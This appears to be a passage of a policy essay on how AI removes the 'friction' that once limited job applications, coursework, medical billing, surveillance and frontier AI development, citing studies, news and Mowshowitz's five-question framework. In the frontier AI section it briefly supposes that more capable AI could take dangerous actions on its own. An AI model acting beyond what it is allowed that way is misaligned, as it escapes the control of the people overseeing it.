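Automated interviews are cheaper. Walker reports that an AI system has interviewed about 63 per cent of US applicants, and that 38 per cent have abandoned an application because it required such an interview. If the people who leave are those with other offers, this friction removes good candidates first. According to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), AI systems that assess applications prefer those written by particular models, and this preference does not depend on the candidate's quality.

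A cap on applications gives people a reason to save them for the jobs that suit them best. When Freelancer.com launched its AI tool, it allowed free members 6 bids a month, while $4.99 bought 50 and $8.95 bought 100. Cui and colleagues suggest that these caps may explain why the tool did not immediately bring a flood of applications. But applications per job doubled over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied. Applications per worker rose by only 23 per cent, while the number of workers applying, which a cap on each person doesn't limit, rose by 46 per cent. The caps also favoured those who could pay, because the $8.95 plan included the AI tool as well as the extra bids.

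*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who can see applicants' credentials and work history but must judge their other qualities from material they can polish. Some applicants can polish with much less effort than others, and the employer can't tell which ones. In the model, the best hiring rule maximizes the value of the hires minus the effort applicants spend. As differences in polishing skill grow, that rule approaches choosing on credentials and work history alone, and no lottery or more sophisticated scoring system avoids this.

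While those differences remain limited, Qian and Yu recommend that employers hire people with strong credentials directly, without asking for a letter or assignment. Some of the others can still earn a place by submitting something demanding enough that weak candidates wouldn't find it worth faking. This gives a few people with thin credentials a chance and spares everyone else the work. But an employer that ignores the burden on applicants has little reason to adopt this approach, because it loses nothing by demanding letters that no longer affect its decisions.

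Qian and Yu assume that, among people with the same credentials, skill at polishing is unrelated to ability at the job. This is plausible for surgeons, their example, but less so for programmers, whose work increasingly consists of getting good results from AI.

### Whether the old effort selected the right people

Putting friction back makes sense only if it used to select the right people. Economists have studied this in welfare programmes, where they call a requirement such as queuing or form-filling an ordeal. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that ordeals can direct help to those who need it most. Eyal and Herlitz give the example of two people, one of whom would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and the other only 10. An ordeal that reduces well-being by 11 units deters only the second person, though it cuts the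 first person's gain to 89. An ordeal that takes time may also deter richer people more, because their time is worth more money.

A field experiment in Indonesia supported the theory. In some villages, people who wanted a cash benefit had to apply in person, while in others officials enrolled households automatically, using the same asset test. The recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply, probably because richer households expected to fail the test and didn't bother. Moving the application site further away reduced the number of applications but didn't target the money any better at poor households.

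In the United States, more friction had the opposite effect. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examines the closure of Social Security Administration field offices that helped people file disability claims. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of recipients fell by 16 per cent. If the whole fall in recipients came from people who gave up applying, those people would have qualified at 1.6 times the average rate. The effects were largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions. An appendix shows that the standard economic model allows either result. If the ordeal takes mental effort instead of time, it can deter the people the programme is meant to help.

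A cover letter takes mental effort, so its value depends on whether people who find it difficult to write are also worse at the job. That seems likely for a copywriter but much less so for a welder. On Freelancer.com, the time spent on a proposal did predict good work. Employers there also valued proposals that responded to the particular job, and Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they cared about correct English or a professional tone, so the old system tested more than writing.

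These data cover only people who applied, however. If Mowshowitz is right that most people applied for too few jobs, the effort of applying also kept out suitable candidates. After ChatGPT's release, the share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the platform rose from 12.5 to 20.7 per cent. Some of them may be good workers whom the effort used to discourage. Cui and colleagues also cite research in which software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without reducing employers' satisfaction. For those applicants, the difficulty of writing had hidden their ability. A short supervised task would give employers better evidence than a return to tedious applications, and Indonesia's experience suggests that the task should be small.

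### Coursework

Mowshowitz expects education to break down first, though he thinks this could turn out well for actual learning. Essays written at home used to show teachers what students could do. Supervised exams can do that instead, but students also learned by writing the essays. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) tested how AI help affects learning among nearly a thousand secondary-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm. An exam alone would have accurately measured the first group's poorer learning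 but not prevented it. The hints made the exercises much easier while keeping the part of the effort that taught the students something.

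## Use in policy: medical billing, surveillance and frontier AI

Like the designers of the Turkish students' hints, policymakers have to decide which effort to keep when AI makes something easy. Mowshowitz offers principles for this rather than a procedure, but they amount to five questions:

1. What level is the action at?
2. What does the friction do, if anything?
3. How far does AI move the action, and how far does it move the alternatives?
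4. How will each side respond once people have had time to adjust?
5. Should a new cost replace the old one, or should the system stop depending on friction?

Mowshowitz thinks it looks inconsistent but isn't hypocritical to allow something only while it remains annoying to do. If a harmful action can't be kept at level 2, people may reasonably argue for moving it up to level 3 rather than letting it fall to level 1.

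LessWrong's editors picked the essay out for wider attention, and the curation notice under the LessWrong copy calls the concept "an important building block" for designing incentives and societies. Mowshowitz reuses the essay's title as a heading in his newsletter, including in *AI #164* (April 2026), where he applies the idea to medical bills. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) describes the same billing problem as a "coding arms race" but doesn't cite the essay.

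### Medical billing

American doctors usually bill insurers for an office visit at one of five tiers of complexity, and their notes have to justify the tier. Writing those notes is tedious, but an AI scribe can listen to the visit and draft them. Many scribes also suggest billing codes. Charging in full for a complicated visit has therefore moved from level 2 friction to level 1 or lower.

Trang (2026), in *Everyone agrees AI scribes are increasing health care costs*, quotes Bobby DuPre, a rheumatologist and chief medical information officer for clinics at FMOL Health in Louisiana. DuPre says that burnt-out doctors often write only enough to justify the third billing tier, even when the visit was long or complex enough for the fourth or fifth. Insurers thus spent less because writing notes was tedious, but they did so by underpaying tired doctors, whose patients were not necessarily simpler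 to treat.

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an insurer, told Trang that its costs per visit had risen 30 per cent since 2021, probably because of AI tools, but Trang adds that AI's share is unclear. AI scribes are unlikely to explain the early part of the rise, since even the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did not offer them until August 2023. Mowshowitz, who was working from Trang's article, mistakenly attributes the 30 per cent rise to a UCSF study. The article's figure for UCSF is about $3,000 a year per physician.

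That figure comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which compared 698 UCSF physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. It measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit, worth about $1.30 at Medicare rates. According to UCSF, adopters' weekly units rose by 5.8 per cent and weekly visits by 2.8 per cent. So about half the extra billing came from seeing more patients, and billing per visit rose by roughly 3 per cent, a tenth of the figure Mowshowitz gives.

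The physicians chose whether to adopt the scribes, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Holmgren and colleagues also can't tell whether the additional units reflect more services, more accurate records or exaggeration. Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but the data end in April 2025, before some insurers began to respond.

Other estimates vary widely. *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (Advisory Board, 2026) describes a study of five academic health centres in which revenue rose by $167 a month per clinician. Suki, a company that sells scribes, puts the gain at $1,688 a month. FMOL Health, which uses Suki, reports $862 a month from additional fourth-tier visits alone. Sellers and insurers both have reasons to quote high figures, sellers to hospitals and insurers to the public. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*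 (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross estimate that AI-assisted coding in hospitals had added $942 million to costs through 2025. According to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026), the companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead.

There is less dispute that scribes push charges up. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, told Trang that insurers, investors and health systems all agreed in private that they do.

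Pearson says insurers can pay the higher bills, downgrade expensive visits to a cheaper tier, or cut the rates they pay everyone. Some insurers already downgrade visits. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims in the top two tiers by one tier unless the notes clearly supported the charge. Cigna told Trang that the average difference is $50 a visit.

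A general rate cut would leave doctors without AI scribes worse off. For example, a doctor might see 100 patients and charge $100 for 60 of the visits and $150 for the other 40, making $12,000. With a scribe, the doctor charges $100 for 40 visits and $150 for 60, making $13,000. If nearly every doctor does this, the insurer can return to its old spending by cutting all rates by 7.7 per cent. Doctors with scribes then make $12,000 again, minus the price of the software, while a doctor without one makes $11,077 for the same work.

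The economist Daniel Polsky, who co-wrote the brief, expects clinics in poor areas to be among the losers because they adopt these tools late. Mowshowitz also expects anyone without AI tools to fall behind. But if the scribes' notes are accurate, a rate cut also moves money towards doctors whose patients really are complicated.

Mowshowitz adds two options, which are to introduce new friction or to redesign billing completely. New friction works only if AI can't remove it as easily as the old. Requiring longer notes would fail because AI scribes can write them at almost no cost. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the notes the doctor signed. If exaggerating a visit gains a doctor $50 and auditors check one visit in 50, a penalty above $2,500 means that exaggerating loses money on average. The audits would place little burden on honest doctors,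 provided that auditors can reliably tell exaggeration from a difference of opinion.

Paying a fixed sum per patient per year would remove the reward for charging more per visit, but would still reward recording more illnesses if the sum rises with them. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a sum for each older person they cover, and pays more for people with more recorded illnesses, so thorough notes raise the insurers' income at the taxpayer's expense. Dai and colleagues cite a Virginia health system where a scribe increased the recorded diagnoses that count towards such payments by 14 per cent per visit, although the scribe's maker published that figure. Officials already reduce the payments to allow for intensive coding. If they stopped adjusting for illness altogether, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people.

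Mowshowitz thinks scribes also improve care because doctors remember more, make fewer mistakes and are more attentive. One patient of 15 years said DuPre had never been so engaged. DuPre now summarises each visit aloud for the patient and the software, which prompts patients to raise things he missed. More visits cost insurers more in the short run, but they also give patients more care. A rate cut that brought total payments back to their old level would cut payment for this extra care as well as for any exaggerated billing.

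The response could itself do harm. Tinglong Dai, who also co-wrote the brief, worries that if insurers demand proof of treatment before they accept a diagnosis, doctors will order unnecessary treatment to provide that proof.

### Surveillance

Privacy can depend on friction too, because watching people takes time and money. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court let the FBI refuse to give journalists a man's criminal record, which the bureau had compiled from police and court records around the country. Much of that information was already public somewhere, but the court held that people have an interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, which a single file destroys. This matches Mowshowitz's principle that making something easier can change what kind of act it is.

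In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that a team of agents following a suspect by car costs about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days costs about 36 cents an hour, more than 700 times less. They proposed that courts should treat a new technique as an invasion of privacy if it makes surveillance ten times cheaper, even though the old technique was not one.

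Trackers made information cheap to collect, but someone still had to interpret it. If an analyst needs ten hours at $50 an hour to profile one person from purchased location and browsing records, profiling a million people costs $500 million. If AI does it for $1 each, the cost is $1 million, and an agency no longer needs a reason to single anyone out. Governments also hold their own records. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) write in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used AI to combine federal data that officials had deliberately kept apart.

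Surveillance was part of the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War in early 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can turn them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei wasn't applying Mowshowitz's scale, but his argument is about load-bearing friction. When legislators left those purchases unregulated, the work needed to use the data still limited what an agency could do with it.

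The department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed a contract that accepted lawful use as the general standard. OpenAI pointed to the contract's limits on surveillance and to its own technical control over how the models run, and its researcher Boaz Barak publicly defended the deal. Critics replied that a promise to obey existing law doesn't close a gap in that law. OpenAI then added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance, including the use of purchased data for it.

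Anthropic sued, and in April Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that a court in Washington would rule in May. The lawsuit concerns how the department treated a supplier, so buying data would remain legal whichever way the court ruled.

A supplier's refusal is a weak form of replacement friction, because the customer can go to another supplier. It works only if every company with a good enough model refuses, or if the alternatives are much worse. A law requiring a warrant for bulk purchases would apply whichever model an agency used. A cap on how many people an agency may profile would more directly address how easy profiling has become, but someone outside the agency would have to check the count.

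### Frontier AI

Mowshowitz wants the deployment and use of AI to stay at level 1 unless it poses catastrophic or existential risks. He places the development of models that "might kill everyone" at level 2, and wants governments to be able to move it to level 3 or 4 immediately if they have to, which includes gathering the information they would need to decide. He worries that more capable AI could make actions at levels 3 to 5 easy, or start taking them on its own, so friction on developing such a model also protects the friction on those actions.

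The European Union has some of the powers this would require. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026), since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, which it might accept as a cost of doing business. Fines suit harms that money can compensate for, so the powers to inspect and block models matter more for catastrophic risks.

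But those powers mainly concern models that companies bring to market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers companies' internal testing. If they are right, the EU has put more friction on deployment than on development, the opposite of what Mowshowitz recommends.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. That would immediately put development at level 3 or 4. If Reason is right that the ban would cover today's systems, it would also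 raise ordinary use well above level 1.

The choice between banning now and keeping the option to ban later depends largely on how much warning there will be. Waiting makes sense if officials can recognise a dangerous model during training and stop the work within days. It makes much less sense if a company could finish such a model before anyone outside noticed, or if a government would hesitate to act against an industry it had come to depend on. Colorado's difficulty in giving up betting tax is a small example of that hesitation. A supporter of the ban could use Mowshowitz's reasoning to argue that if level 2 won't hold, development belongs at level 3. But a ban in one country alone would make developing the same models elsewhere more attractive, so relative friction counts against it.

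Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, also removes the option. A government can stop a company from offering a service, but it can't recall files that people around the world have copied. A dangerous model with public weights would stay near level 1 regardless of the law.

### A rival account of how AI harms institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, explain the damage differently. They argue that AI weakens universities, courts, the press and other civic institutions even when people use it as its designers intended. People who hand work to AI lose skills and stop passing them on to colleagues. Automated decisions hide moral choices and remove the points at which someone could object. People who deal with software instead of each other lose the trust and shared purpose that an institution needs.

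This differs from the friction account if, for example, an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI that refuses exactly the claims the staff would have refused. Nobody files more claims or wins fewer, so someone asking Mowshowitz's questions would find little to worry about. Hartzog and Silbey would still object. They point out that a patient in this position may learn only that a treatment now costs more, and not whether there was a good reason. The insurer also stops training people to judge difficult claims and has fewer employees who might protest against a bad rule. Their example of such a protest is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders in 1983 by not reporting an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a false alarm.

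A fee or a cap can bring the number of claims back down, but it can't restore any of this. The insurer would need people who still decide some claims themselves, explain their decisions and have the authority to overrule the software. Mowshowitz comes closest to this point when he says effort was the purpose of schoolwork, but his five reasons for load-bearing friction don't include the skill people gain by doing the work.

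Hartzog and Silbey go too far in the other direction when they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions." Their claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas looks weaker now that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems. Mowshowitz noted in April that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved one of Paul Erdős's. On isolation, they cite a survey in which 42 per cent of people who received shoddy AI-generated work from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy afterwards. DuPre's patient had the opposite experience, because the software freed her doctor to pay attention to her.

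The evidence on skills is mixed as well. Mowshowitz's newsletter describes an experiment by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and others in which people used AI to pull together complex legal materials. They did better on later work done without AI, apparently because they had understood the law better. But when people used AI to revise what they had already written, weaker writers improved and stronger ones got worse. A law firm that wants to keep its skills would therefore have to decide task by task where to use AI, and counting its briefs wouldn't help it decide.
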